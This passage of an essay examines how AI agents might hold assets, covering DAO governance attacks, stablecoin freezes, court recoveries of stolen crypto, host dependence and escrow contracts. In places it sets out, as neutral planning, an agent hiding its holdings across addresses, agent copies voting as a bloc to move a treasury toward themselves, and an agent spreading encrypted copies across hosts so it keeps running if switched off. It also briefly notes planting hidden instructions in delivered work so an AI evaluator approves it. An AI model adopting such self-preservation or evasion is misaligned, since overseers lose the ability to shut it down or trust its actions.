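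On 16 April 2022 an attacker deposited enough Beans to submit two proposals, one to donate $250,000 to Ukraine and another to send Beanstalk's assets to the attacker. According to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*, the developers noticed something odd but did not realise that an attack was in progress.

The next day the attacker took out a flash loan, which requires no collateral because the borrower must repay it within the same transaction. If the borrower doesn't, the network cancels the whole transaction, including the loan. The attacker borrowed more than a billion dollars in stablecoins, exchanged them for tokens that Beanstalk accepted, and deposited these. According to Stephens's *Flash loan governance vulnerability*, this gave the attacker about 79 per cent of the votes. The attacker then triggered the emergency route, received the assets,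 and repaid the loan, all in one transaction.

The security firm PeckShield estimated the loss at 182 million dollars, the figure usually cited. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) puts the theft at about 77 million dollars in assets other than Beanstalk's own. PeckShield's figure also includes Beans, Beanstalk's own tokens, which lost about 90 per cent of their value afterwards. The attacker made between 75 and 80 million dollars.

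A snapshot taken before the vote would have made the flash loan useless, because the attacker held the borrowed tokens for only one transaction. A snapshot would not have stopped someone who bought the tokens or borrowed them for a week. Beanstalk instead replaced the voting contract with a wallet that several community members control together, according to *Hack Analysis* by gmhacker.eth.

### Steem and Hive

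Steem was a blockchain for a social network, Steemit, that paid people for popular posts. Holders who staked their tokens elected twenty "witnesses" to run the blockchain. Each account could vote for up to thirty witnesses, and its full stake counted toward each one, so the group of voters with the most stake could fill every seat.

In February 2020 Justin Sun, founder of the Tron blockchain, bought the company behind Steemit. The purchase included about 65 million Steem tokens that the founders had mined in 2016, before most people knew the network was running. Users feared he would use the tokens to take over the network. On 23 February the witnesses installed, without announcing it first, software that froze his tokens.

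Sun turned to the exchanges for help, and on 2 March Binance, Huobi and his own exchange, Poloniex, staked their customers' tokens and voted for his witnesses, who lifted the freeze. Staking locked those tokens for up to 13 weeks. Dan Hensley, one of Sun's leading opponents, said Binance had used almost a million of his own tokens against him. Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, later said the exchange hadn't known the change was contentious, and it withdrew its support. Both sides then bought tokens to win witness seats. Hensley alone spent $400,000, but Sun's side won.

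On 20 March his opponents launched Hive, a copy of Steem with the same accounts and balances, except that they withheld the coins of Sun and of people who had supported his witnesses. The *Steem Consensus Witness Statement*, by the witnesses who stayed on Steem, counts 326 such users with 83.2 million tokens, about 23 per cent of the supply. Hive's founders argued that the founders of a new blockchain may give its coins to whomever they like. The statement replies that Hive first copied every balance and then moved the coins out of these users' accounts, which it calls a violation of their property rights.

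The same statement announced that Steem would seize the holdings of Hive's supporters. It accused them of spamming, spreading rumours and undermining the network, and imposed the same penalty on all of them regardless of what each had done. On 20 May the upgrade took 23.6 million Steem tokens, worth about 6.3 million dollars, from 64 accounts, according to CoinDesk's *Steem Hard Fork Confiscates $6.3M, Community Immediately Takes It Back* (2020). Sun denied any involvement. Someone immediately sent the tokens to the exchange Bittrex and asked it to return them to their owners. Bittrex held on to them, and some of the owners sued it in June.

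Owners who lost their coins on the other side's blockchain kept their coins on their own side's. This reduced their losses, particularly for Hive's supporters, whose new blockchain was soon worth about three times as much as Steem.

### Juno and the wrong address

Juno gave away its first tokens in October 2021 to people who had staked the token of a related blockchain, Cosmos. No address was supposed to receive more than 50,000. Other holders accused an investor, Takumi Asano, of getting round this limit by using many addresses. Reports of his holdings range from 2.5 million to just over 3 million tokens.

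In March 2022 Juno's holders passed Proposal 16, which called for cutting one large holder's balance to 50,000 tokens. He had broken no rule in the code. Supporters worried that he might sell all his tokens at once. They were then worth about 120 million dollars, and the sale could have exhausted the money available to buy Juno on decentralised exchanges. Blockworks' *Juno’s DAO Votes To Confiscate $35M in Tokens From Whale* reports that a further vote, on Proposal 20, approved moving the tokens to a wallet under the community's control. The proposal passed with 71 per cent in favour.

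The upgrade ran on 4 May and took the tokens, but the programmers had pasted in the wrong address, and the tokens went to one that nobody has a key for. More than 120 validators had installed the software without noticing the error, according to Benzinga's *Copy-Paste Error Sends $36M In Crypto To Wrong Wallet*. One validator, Daniel Hwang, said that validators should check the code they run. By then the price had fallen from about $40 per token to under $13, so the tokens were worth between $36 million and $38 million.

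Holders then voted on Proposal 21, which would rewrite the record again and send the tokens to the intended wallet. Safeheron's *Juno Unexpectedly Transferred $36 Million in Cryptocurrency to Wrong Wallet Address* puts support for the proposal at 97.55 per cent. Parity's customers never got a similar correction for their frozen ether. Juno's holders could consider one because they had already accepted that a vote could move tokens without a key.

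### Defences for a minority

The Beanstalk attacker, who had no lasting interest in the protocol, briefly gained control of the vote and took what belonged to everyone else. On Juno, a majority of holders who meant to stay followed the rules as written and took one person's tokens. Steem had elements of both, since Sun won with votes that belonged to the exchanges' customers, while the witnesses who first froze his tokens had won their seats in ordinary elections.

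A single token holder can also dominate a vote that looks like a majority decision. In June 2022 users of Solend, a lending service on the Solana blockchain, approved emergency powers to take over the account of its largest borrower, then reversed the decision in a second vote. Fortune (2022) reports that one wallet, whose owner had paid 700,000 dollars for extra voting power, accounted for 90 per cent of the votes in one of these polls.

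Most defences work better against capture than against a lasting majority.

| Defence | Against a captured vote | Against a lasting majority |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot before voting | Makes flash loans useless | No effect |
| Delay before voting or execution | Gives others time to respond and makes borrowing more expensive | Helps owners who can leave in time |
| Supermajority | Raises the cost of control | Helps a minority large enough to block |
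| Veto by a committee | Can stop an obvious theft | Helps if the committee sides with the minority |
| Limit on spending per proposal | Reduces the loss | Slows the loss |
| Right to leave with a share of the treasury | Saves those who notice in time | Saves those who notice in time |

A two-thirds requirement would not have helped Asano, since 71 per cent voted for Proposal 20. Members of Nouns, a DAO that sells NFTs, had better protection. When a large group disagreed with the rest, it moved its proportional share of the treasury to a new DAO, where each member could then cash out.

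This right to leave has to cover the asset at risk. A member of Nouns leaves with part of a common fund, but Asano's tokens were in his own wallet on a blockchain whose operators could empty it. He could have left only by selling them, at whatever price buyers would pay for so many. Any delay between a vote and a seizure also has to be long enough for owners to withdraw their assets. If the delay is two days and withdrawals are limited to 2 per cent a day, an agent could save only 4 per cent of its holdings.

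Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, has proposed a stronger deterrent. According to The Defiant, he suggested that a community should respond to a very bad vote by splitting off, as Hive did, and destroying the tokens of those who supported it. Attackers would then expect to lose the tokens they used. But somebody has to decide which votes were bad, and on Hive the people who decided this withheld the coins of 326 users.

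### An AI agent as a voter

An AI agent can vote with its tokens without proving who it is, so it has more say here than in court. It could also help with low turnout, because reading every proposal, including its code, is tedious for a person but takes an agent little effort. Over two months in 2023, an attacker submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals to Synthetify, an exchange on Solana, to check that nobody was watching, and then passed another that took the DAO's assets. A single agent reading the proposals could at least have raised the alarm. Buterin suggests AI as a remedy for voters' fatigue, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026).

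Voting offers little protection to a rich owner whom others can outvote. Suppose AI agents hold 2 per cent of a token. If the other holders seized this share and divided it, their own holdings would grow by only about 2 per cent, which would hardly justify the damage to confidence in the token. If the agents held 30 per cent, the others would gain about 43 per cent (30 ÷ 70), and the agents still couldn't block a vote that required a two-thirds majority. The agents are most at risk when their share is just below the level needed to block a vote, because that is when the others can take the most.

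Fear was a motive in these cases, as well as greed. Steem's witnesses froze Sun's tokens because of what he might do with them, and Juno's holders feared that Asano would sell. Many people would probably find an AI system with a large share of the votes at least as alarming. An agent could make itself less visible by spreading its tokens over many addresses, but Juno's voters punished Asano for doing that.

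AI agents could also be the ones taking assets. If holders of 5 per cent of tokens usually vote, agents that own 6 per cent and always vote have a majority in practice. Copies of one model, given the same proposal and similar goals, will often vote the same way without conspiring. They might vote to move a treasury into a fund that benefits them, and the human minority would need the same right to leave. Their developer could also steer all their votes with one update and take control of the DAO without buying any tokens.

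Some DAOs are trying to limit the power of wealth by giving each verified person one vote in some of their decisions. With AI agents, this approach makes the problem worse. If each copy of an agent counts as a person, whoever can afford to run the most copies gets the most votes. If no copy counts, agents own tokens but only people vote on what happens to those tokens.

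## Assets that depend on issuers, hardware and courts

A vote or a fork takes an agent's tokens by changing the ledger. An agent can also keep all its tokens but lose their value, because most of them stand for something outside the blockchain that somebody has to hand over. The programming agent's 800 tokens are worth 800 dollars only as long as people expect the issuer to pay a dollar for each.

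### From native coins to model weights

The table ranks six kinds of asset by how much of their value the ledger controls, starting with the most.

| Asset | What the ledger settles | Who else has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Native coin, such as ether or bitcoin | Who can spend it | The blockchain's operators, and people willing to buy it |
| Stablecoin | Who has a claim to a dollar, unless the issuer blocks it | The issuer, its banks and their regulators |
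| Token bridged from another blockchain | Who has a claim to the original token | Whoever controls the bridge, and the operators of both blockchains |
| Tokenised house or share | Who holds the token | The company behind the token, and a court if that company refuses |
| Rented computing power | Who holds the voucher | The data centre, for every hour of use |
| The agent's own model weights | At most, which file is the original | Everyone who has a copy, above all the developer |

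A native coin is part of the blockchain, so nobody has to deliver anything when it changes hands. But the ledger doesn't set the coin's price, and ether fell by nearly 6 per cent within hours of the Binance theft.

A stablecoin avoids most of these swings but depends on a company and its banks. In March 2023 Circle, which issues USDC, disclosed that 3.3 billion dollars of its reserves were in Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed. USDC dropped below 90 cents over a weekend, through no fault in the code or the blockchain, and recovered only after the American government guaranteed the bank's deposits.

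A bridge locks a token on one blockchain and issues a substitute on another. In February 2022 an attacker made the Wormhole bridge issue 120,000 substitute ether on Solana without depositing any real ether, then exchanged most of them for ether that other people had deposited. The loss was about 320 million dollars. Jump Crypto, a trading firm that supported Wormhole, replaced the missing ether. Otherwise the remaining substitutes would have lost most of their backing. It is debatable whether a bridged token belongs below a stablecoin in the table, because a well-made bridge for ether may involve no company that can block an address. A bridged stablecoin, however, has the weaknesses of both the bridge and the stablecoin.

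An agent with a voucher for a thousand hours on a data centre's processors depends on the data centre to honour it every time the agent uses it. Computing power is also a poor way to save, since nobody can store an unused hour and the processors will be outdated within a few years.

An AI model's weights are the billions of numbers that make up the model, stored as a file. A ledger can record the file's hash, which lets anyone check whether a copy is genuine. But a seller who transfers a token for the weights can keep a copy of the file. UNIDROIT's definition of control includes the ability to keep others from the asset's benefits. An agent doesn't have that ability over its own weights as long as the developer has another copy.

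### Ownership and possession

*Blockchain Economics* (Abadi and Brunnermeier, 2018) distinguishes owning a thing from possessing it. The owner of a house is the person named on the deed, and the possessor is whoever lives there. If someone sells a car by transferring a token, the blockchain's operators can confirm that the buyer now has the token, but they can't see whether the buyer has the car. A buyer who never gets the car needs somebody to enforce the sale.

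This limits what a blockchain can do for people with weak property rights. Abadi and Brunnermeier think it could help where a government is willing to protect owners but keeps poor records. If the government refuses to enforce some of the claims in a clear public record, a blockchain is useless. An AI agent faces this second problem. It could hold a token for a house and show an unbroken chain of transfers, but a court that doesn't recognise it as an owner won't evict a tenant on its behalf.

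A private company could do the enforcing instead, and in Abadi and Brunnermeier's model its future income keeps it honest. The company earns a fee *L* in each period and can save money by enforcing less than it promised. If customers notice, they all leave and it earns nothing more. It enforces fully if

*L* ≥ (1/*δ* − 1) × 1/*s*,

where *δ* is today's value of a dollar received one period later, and *s* is how much the chance of customers noticing rises with each dollar the company saves.

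A registrar that earns 1 million dollars a year in fees can expect future fees worth about 20 million dollars today, at an interest rate of 5 per cent. Cheating a customer out of a house worth 500,000 dollars would lose it money on average if doing so raised the risk of losing all its other customers by more than 2.5 percentage points. But this risk deters cheating only if the other customers see the case as a warning to themselves. If the registrar cheats only AI agents, its human customers may feel safe and stay.

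Forks make the enforcer more powerful. After a blockchain splits, the two versions may list different owners for the same house, and the enforcer can deliver the house to only one of those owners. Abadi and Brunnermeier prove that in their model there is always an equilibrium in which everyone uses the version the enforcer prefers, because the enforcer can threaten to ignore entries on any other.

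When a blockchain splits, stablecoin issuers can also choose the version on which their tokens keep their value. When Ethereum replaced its miners with validators in September 2022, some miners kept running the old version. Tether, the largest stablecoin issuer, and Circle had already announced that they would support only the new one. Ether holders had coins they could sell on both blockchains, as after the 2016 split. Someone with 800 dollar-pegged tokens also had 800 on each blockchain, but the ones on the miners' version were worthless.

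A hard fork that emptied the addresses of AI agents would hurt them more if they held stablecoins than if they held ether. Their ether would survive on the blockchain used by people who rejected the fork, but their stablecoins would survive only if the issuer rejected it too.

### How an issuer blocks an address

Tether's contract on Ethereum contains a table of balances and a second table of blocked addresses, which only Tether's administrators can change. If the programming agent's tokens are Tether's USDT and it tries to spend 200 of them, validators run the contract as usual. The contract first checks whether the agent's address is blocked. If it is, the payment fails, even though the signature is valid.

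The administrators can also set a blocked balance to zero and issue the same number of new tokens to someone else. Circle's contract for USDC checks the recipient as well as the sender, so a blocked address can't receive tokens either. Validators process these actions as ordinary transactions, without a vote or fork.

Tether and Circle both used this power within hours of the Binance theft. Tether's chief executive, Paolo Ardoino, said his company had frozen about 1.6 billion dollars, and Circle's, Jeremy Allaire, reported more than 800 million, according to Geo News (2026). Together, these amounts are more than a third of the 6.34 billion dollars stolen. Sergej Kunz, a co-founder of the trading service 1inch, said in Khaleej Times' *Binance hack* (2026) that these freezes and other companies' blocks had "significantly limited" where the attackers could move the money.

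The theft from Bitget a month earlier shows how much the ability to freeze stolen funds depends on the type of asset. The Block reports that the attackers took about 388 million dollars, mostly in XRP and ether, and that issuers froze only about 318,000 dollars of it, less than a tenth of 1 per cent. The article is favourable to Binance, but that doesn't affect the comparison.

An owner who mainly fears thieves might therefore prefer stablecoins, and one who fears companies and governments might prefer ether. The case for stablecoins is weaker for an AI agent, because freezing stolen money doesn't return it. Some issuers and exchanges release frozen funds only under a court order. The injunction that Binance obtained in Abu Dhabi froze up to $6.5 billion worldwide and came with orders to hand over specific assets. The US Justice Department separately obtained permission to seize or restrain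 more than $1.2 billion. An agent whose savings were stolen might persuade Tether to block the thief, but it would then need a person or company to claim the money, and that claimant could keep it.

The agent has the same difficulty if an issuer blocks its address by mistake. A human customer can send a passport and an explanation of where the money came from, and can sue if that fails. An agent may have records of every payment but nobody to present them on its behalf.

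### How an English court recovered the Wormhole money

Ether has no issuer, but its owner often uses it through contracts that somebody can change. In early 2023, the Wormhole attacker used Oasis, a service for managing loans on Ethereum, to deposit part of the stolen money as collateral and borrow stablecoins against it. The deposit was in a form of ether. He also switched on an Oasis feature that automatically adjusts a loan when prices move. The feature needed permission to act on his deposit, and Oasis's administrators could replace the feature's code.

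On 16 February, a group of friendly hackers showed Oasis that it could retrieve the assets, according to FXStreet's *Crypto assets tied to $320 million Wormhole hack retrieved by Oasis* (2023). Five days later, the High Court of England and Wales ordered Oasis to take "all necessary steps" to retrieve them. Oasis used its administrators' access to take assets worth about 140 million dollars and sent them to a third party authorised by the court. Blockworks traced the transactions and concluded that Jump Crypto had got its money back, though the firm declined to comment.

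CoinDesk (2023) reports that Oasis called the route "a previously unknown vulnerability" in the design of its administrators' access, and stressed that this access existed only to protect users' assets. Both claims may well be true. The administrators had kept the access for emergencies, and apparently nobody at Oasis realised it could empty a customer's account until outsiders demonstrated it. After that demonstration, the court could order Oasis to use the access.

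The court ordered a company that had to obey it to act, and the company used its own keys to carry out the order. This required neither the attacker's key nor the cooperation of Ethereum's validators. A careful agent should therefore find out who can change the contract that holds its savings, or any service it has allowed to act on those savings, and where those people live.

The owner's anonymity is not much of an obstacle either. In *Law v Persons Unknown and Huobi*, another English case from 2023, the court froze two offshore accounts at the exchange Huobi and was later satisfied that the funds in them came from a fraud on the claimant. It then ordered Huobi to move the cryptocurrency into England and Wales so that the claimant could enforce his judgments against those assets (Debevoise, *Commercial Court Orders Crypto Exchange to Transfer Frozen Assets into Jurisdiction*, 2023).

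English judges can make orders against "persons unknown" because fraud victims often can't find out who robbed them. Someone who claims an AI agent's savings could use the same procedure. It is unclear what a court would do if it turned out that no person was behind the address, but the agent couldn't appear in court to argue the point. The exchange or service holding the assets would probably have little reason to argue it for the agent.

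### Contracts that nobody owns

An American court has considered a case in which there was nobody to give orders to. The Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen cryptocurrency. The department relied mainly on a 1977 law that lets the president block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Six users with ordinary reasons for wanting privacy sued, including one who had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers.

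Tornado Cash mixes money in contracts called pools. A user deposits, say, 100 ether, receives a secret password, and can later withdraw the same amount to a different address. The developers could originally change the pools, but in 2020 they gave up that power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. At least twenty contracts then became impossible to alter or remove.

The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi ruled for the users on 26 November 2024. Judge Don Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that owning a thing includes being able to keep others from using it. Nobody could keep anyone from using the pools, and even with the sanctions in place, the North Korean hackers could withdraw their money.

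The Treasury replied that its definition of property covered "contracts of any nature" and "services of any nature". Willett answered that a contract needs at least two parties, and a user of the pools has only software on the other side. He considered the pools tools for providing a service, not services themselves. He also rejected the lower court's comparison of the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin. A vending machine's owner can restock, move or unplug it, he wrote, but nobody could shut down the pools.

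The court distinguished these pools from contracts that somebody can still change, whose managers could disconnect them to comply with sanctions. The law firm BCLP expects this distinction to limit how widely the ruling applies, since many DAOs keep some control over the services they run (*Fifth Circuit rules OFAC cannot sanction Tornado Cash*). An upgrade key or emergency committee that helps repair faulty code may therefore also bring a contract within the government's reach.

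This reasoning would give some protection to an agent that keeps its savings in a contract nobody can change, because the Treasury couldn't block the contract itself as property under the 1977 law. But the court did not decide who owned the ether inside the pools, and the coins in a savings contract could still belong to the agent's developer or principal. If that owner were a foreigner under sanctions, the Treasury could forbid Americans to deal in the coins. If the coins had no human owner, the Treasury would have trouble finding a foreign person with an interest in them, but a thief could also argue that they were nobody's property when he took them.

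The ruling protected only the contracts. On the day of the original sanctions, Circle froze about 75,000 dollars of USDC at Tornado Cash's addresses, while ether continued to flow through the pools. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, but prosecutors still pursued the developers. A Dutch court had already sentenced Alexey Pertsev to five years and four months in prison, which he appealed, and in August 2025 an American jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Anyone considering building an unstoppable contract for AI agents will probably think of these cases.

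Willett acknowledged that his reading left a gap in the sanctions law and said only Congress could close it. An agent that plans over decades can't assume that Congress will leave the gap open.

### Britain's third kind of property

English law traditionally divides personal property into things in possession, such as a bicycle, and things in action, which are rights that the holder can enforce only by going to court, such as a debt. A bitcoin is not a physical object, and nobody owes the holder anything, so it doesn't fit well into either group. The Law Commission's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent* explains that the Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended confirming that a third category exists.

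In December 2025, Parliament passed the *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, which provides that a thing, including a digital one, can be the object of personal property rights even if it belongs to neither traditional group. The Act applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. A minister called its one operative clause "limited and technical", according to Parallel Parliament's *All 6 contributions to the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*. The clause doesn't list which digital things count, so judges will have to decide. English judges had already been treating cryptocurrency as property for several years, and the Act gives that practice a firmer legal basis.

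The Act deals with what people can own and leaves open who can be an owner, so it does not directly help an AI agent. It gives the company behind the programming agent a firmer claim to the agent's tokens, both against a rival who steals them and against anyone who tries to keep them from the company for the agent's benefit.

An agent whose operator has dissolved is not much better off. When an English company dissolves, its remaining property generally passes to the Crown. Recognizing tokens as property therefore strengthens the Crown's claim to the agent's savings, even if no official knows they exist. The Crown can't spend them without the key, but if the agent moves them to an exchange, or to a contract with an administrator in London, a court order could be served on the exchange or the administrator.

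The Act and *Van Loon* don't contradict each other. The American judges had to decide whether anyone could own a program that everyone could use, while the British clause mainly concerns tokens that one holder can keep from everyone else. An English court could therefore treat an agent's savings as property even if they are held in a contract that American judges say nobody can own.

### Electricity, chips and a host

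Even an agent that holds only native coins in an unchangeable contract needs a computer to spend them, because the contract does nothing by itself. Willett notes that Tornado Cash's pools begin to work only when someone makes a deposit or enters a password, and a savings contract similarly needs a signature. To produce one, the agent needs a working processor, electricity, a network connection and access to its key, and it usually gets them all from a host.

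The agent can't avoid this by moving onto the blockchain. Every validator repeats every calculation, so Ethereum can fit perhaps tens of millions of simple steps into each block, and it adds a block about every twelve seconds. A large language model needs trillions of steps to produce a single answer. A blockchain can store the agent's savings and enforce rules for spending them, but the model that decides what to buy has to run somewhere else, so the agent itself is much more like Willett's vending machine than like the pools.

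The host may switch the agent off for many reasons, most of them ordinary. The agent's prepaid credit may run out, or the host may go bankrupt, close an old data centre or decide that the customer is too much trouble. If running the agent costs 20 dollars a day, its 800 tokens last forty days. After that it may still have valuable assets that take longer to sell, but it can no longer sign the sale. A state can also order the host to stop running the agent. None of this changes the ledger, so anyone who looks up the agent's address will still see the full balance.

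A host who can't steal an agent's coins can still demand money by threatening to switch the agent off. This resembles Williamson's ideal hostage, since staying on is worth a great deal to the agent and perhaps very little to the host. The host has to make the demand before switching the agent off, because afterwards nobody can sign the payment.

An agent that keeps encrypted copies of its program with companies in three countries can keep running if one of them refuses service, though this exposes its key in more places. The agent also needs the model's weights. If it rents access to a model that only the developer runs, the extra hosts don't help, because the developer can stop serving that model everywhere at once.

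An agent with its own copy of the weights still needs suitable chips. Small models run on ordinary computers, but the largest need specialised processors that few companies design and even fewer can manufacture. These processors wear out, so an agent that wants to exist for decades must keep finding someone willing to sell or rent it new ones. It could buy a machine through a human, but the machine would still stand in someone else's building and depend on an electricity supply that others can cut.

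An agent that someone has switched off can't spend its coins and has no guardian to act for it. The coins stay at their address, safe from anyone without the key, until somebody chooses to restart the agent. A person in a coma can't spend money either, but the law lets others pay the patient's bills and usually forbids them to take the rest.

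## Escrow, deposits and automatic payment

An agent that has to pay its host every month also needs an income. Suppose another AI agent offers the programming agent 100 tokens for a program that cleans up sales records. If the customer pays first, the programming agent can deliver nothing, and if the programming agent delivers first, the customer can refuse to pay. Neither agent can threaten to sue, as a human business could.

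The usual solution is escrow, in which a third party or a program holds the payment until the agreed conditions are met. On a blockchain, a smart contract can do this.

### One trade through an escrow

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard escrow contract for AI agents on Ethereum. Each job has a client, a provider and an evaluator, and only the evaluator can approve the work.

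The customer creates a job in the contract with a description, a deadline and the evaluator's address. Once the two sides agree on a price, the customer funds the job by moving 100 tokens from its address to the contract. The programming agent can see the tokens there before it starts work. When it finishes the program, it sends the file directly to the customer and records the file's hash in the contract. If the evaluator approves the program, the contract pays the programming agent. If the evaluator rejects it, the customer gets its 100 tokens back.

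If the evaluator does neither before the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund. This protects the customer from a provider that disappears. But the customer also gets a refund if it received a good program and the evaluator never responded.

The customer can also act as its own evaluator, which saves paying a third party. But it can then read the program, reject it and take the refund, so the programming agent again has to trust a customer it doesn't know.

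### What a contract can check

A smart contract can be the evaluator if it can compute the answer from data on the blockchain. This is easiest when both sides are trading tokens on the same blockchain. One transaction can move stablecoins one way and ether the other, and if either transfer fails, the network cancels both.

A contract can also check a calculation by repeating it. *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (2026) describes tests of the ERC-8183 escrow in which the job was to hash documents of up to 42 kilobytes. The evaluating contract computed each hash itself before accepting or rejecting the result. In one version the provider could start this check, so an evaluator couldn't block payment by failing to respond. But the provider still had to get the check done before the deadline, and on a small job the network fee could exceed the pay.

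For larger calculations, the provider can submit a cryptographic proof, a short piece of data that shows the calculation ran correctly without the contract repeating it. Xu (2026) argues in *The Agent Economy* that a contract that checks such proofs can replace both the escrow agent and the court. This is plausible for Xu's example, in which one agent pays another for a computation. The customer for the sales program could also write a hundred tests and demand proof that the program passes them. But the contract would still pay for a program that passes them all and fails on the customer's real records.

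A file is easy to check if both sides know its hash in advance. FairSwap, a protocol for selling such digital goods, delivers the file to the buyer if and only if the seller receives the money. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) considers a guarantee this strong unlikely for physical goods.

An oracle can supply an outside fact such as the price of gold by reporting the median price across several exchanges. But the contract needs an arbitrator to judge whether a market report is good or whether a roofer has fixed a leak.

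### Deposits from both sides

Two traders don't need an evaluator if the contract can check the file and both put down deposits. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari designed such a contract in *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (2018). They mention a precedent from Julius Caesar, who wrote that the Belgae exchanged hostages when they allied against Rome.

Suppose the programming agent stores a client's backup file for a year. The client has lost the original but kept its hash. Getting the file back is worth 150 tokens to the client. The price is 100 tokens, and storage costs the agent 60. Each side also deposits 50 tokens.

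At the end of the year the agent sends the file, encrypted and signed, and the client checks the hash. If the client accepts the file, the contract pays the agent and returns both deposits. If the client complains, it has to submit the signed file, and the contract computes the hash. If the file is wrong, the client gets all its money back and the contract destroys the agent's deposit. If the file is right, the contract pays the agent and destroys the client's deposit. If the client submits something the contract can't decrypt, the contract can't determine who is at fault and destroys all the money. If the client never responds, the money stays locked permanently.

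| What happens | Agent's gain or loss | Client's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Right file, client accepts | +40 | +50 |
| Right file, client complains falsely | +40 | 0 |
| Right file, client never responds | −110 | 0 |
| No storage, wrong file, client proves it | −50 | 0 |
| No storage, unreadable data | −50 | −150 |

Let *P* be the price, *C* the agent's cost, *V* the file's value to the client, and *D*ₐ and *D*꜀ the deposits of the agent and the client. The agent earns *P* − *C* if it delivers and loses *D*ₐ if it sends a wrong file, so delivering pays better if

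*D*ₐ > *C* − *P*.

If storage costs the agent 60 and the price is 100, the agent does better by keeping its promise even without a deposit, because the contract won't pay for a wrong file. The deposit matters if costs rise after the deal. If storage unexpectedly costs 130, the agent loses 30 by keeping its promise, so it does better to keep it only if breaking it would mean losing a deposit of more than 30.

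Once the client has the right file, it gains *V* − *P* by accepting and *V* − *P* − *D*꜀ by lying or staying silent. Any deposit above zero therefore makes accepting the better choice. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari leave the seller's cost out of their model, so they find that any positive deposit is enough for both the client and the seller.

### A party willing to lose money

Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari's result assumes that both sides only want to make money. They acknowledge that it doesn't cover someone willing to lose money to hurt the other side. In the example, a client that has its file and never responds ends up 50 tokens worse off than if it had accepted, but costs the agent 150. An agent that stores nothing and sends unreadable data gives up 90 tokens and costs the client 200.

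They suggest larger deposits as a partial remedy. These make sabotage more expensive, but they also let the saboteur destroy more of the other side's money. No choice of deposits can make both kinds of sabotage cost the saboteur at least as much as the victim. When the client stays silent, this requires the client's deposit to be at least 100 tokens larger than the agent's. When the agent sends unreadable data, it requires the agent's deposit to be at least 110 tokens larger than the client's.

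A client could also extort the agent by threatening to stay silent unless it receives 80 tokens for its approval. The agent might pay, because it would lose 150 if the client carried out the threat. But the client would lose 50 by doing so, which makes the threat hard to believe unless the client can show that its program will carry it out automatically.

Silence can also be accidental, for example if a host switches the client off, and someone then has to bear the loss. Under ERC-8183 the provider goes unpaid if the evaluator is silent, while in the two-deposit contract both sides lose their money if the client is silent. A contract could instead pay the provider unless the client objects in time, but then a provider could send worthless work to a client it knows is switched off.

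Deposits work less well when the contract can't check the goods. *Extracting Smart Contracts Tested and Verified in Coq* (2020) describes an escrow for that situation. At a price of 100 tokens, each side locks 200, and once the buyer confirms receipt, the buyer gets 100 back and the seller gets 300. If the seller ships a broken machine, the buyer recovers 100 tokens by confirming and nothing by refusing. A buyer that cares only about money will confirm, so the seller's reason to be honest is the risk that the buyer will be angry enough to give up 100 tokens. The paper proves that the contract pays the right amounts if both sides complete the procedure, and notes that the buyer may never confirm.

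### Bribing the evaluator

An arbitrator can break this deadlock, but traders then have a reason to bribe the arbitrator. Suppose an arbitrator earns 2 tokens for judging a 100-token job. A provider that delivered nothing can offer the arbitrator 50 tokens for an approval, and both gain. A client that received good work can pay for a rejection, then keep the work and get a refund.

*SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes four such attacks on ERC-8183 and a similar system, as possibilities rather than recorded cases. Besides bribing the evaluator directly, a provider could secretly run it. An attacker could also fill the pool of evaluators with fake identities, or insert its own evaluator by getting a transaction processed just before the assignment. If the evaluator is an AI, the provider might not need a bribe, since it can hide instructions in the work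 to approve it.

In the *ERC-8183* thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum, one developer suggests choosing evaluators at random and making each of them lock up a stake. The contract would destroy the stake of an evaluator that repeatedly judged badly. The developer adds that the evaluator must lose more than it could gain from corruption. If *S* is the stake, *B* the most the evaluator could collect in bribes before anyone stops it, and *q* the chance of being caught, this means

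*q* × *S* > *B*.

An evaluator with twenty 100-token jobs at once could collect up to 2,000 tokens by cheating. If the chance of being caught is one in four, its stake must be more than 8,000 tokens. At 5 per cent interest, locking that up costs 400 tokens a year, which is what the evaluator earns from 200 jobs.

Someone also has to decide whether the evaluator judged badly, and that person can be bribed too. Some systems leave this to a vote of token holders. On the betting site Polymarket, holders of a token called UMA vote on disputed bets. In March 2025 the site paid out a bet as though Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, which it had not yet done. One holder had reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes.

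### Money locked for ten years

The cost of locking up money is small over a week but becomes large over a decade. At 5 per cent a year, 100 tokens grow to about 163 in ten years, so leaving them in escrow without interest forgoes about 63. The storage contract locks up 200 tokens, the price plus both deposits, which forgoes about 126 tokens over ten years. That is more than the 90 tokens the two sides gain from the trade, which stops being worthwhile after about seven and a half years.

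A contract could lend the deposits out to earn interest, but both sides might then lose them if the borrower or the lending platform failed. Aave's lenders nearly lost theirs this way after the Kelp theft. Splitting a long contract into short ones is often better. With monthly payments, the client locks up only one month's price at a time, and if one side stops performing, the other loses at most a month's payment or work.

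Splitting the payment into instalments doesn't work if the whole benefit comes at the end. For example, an agent that expects to be switched off might want to pay a company to restart it in ten years. It has to lock up the full reward beforehand, because it won't be running to make later payments. It also depends on the token keeping its value and on the blockchain's operators leaving the escrow alone until then.

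### Hold-up and unforeseen events

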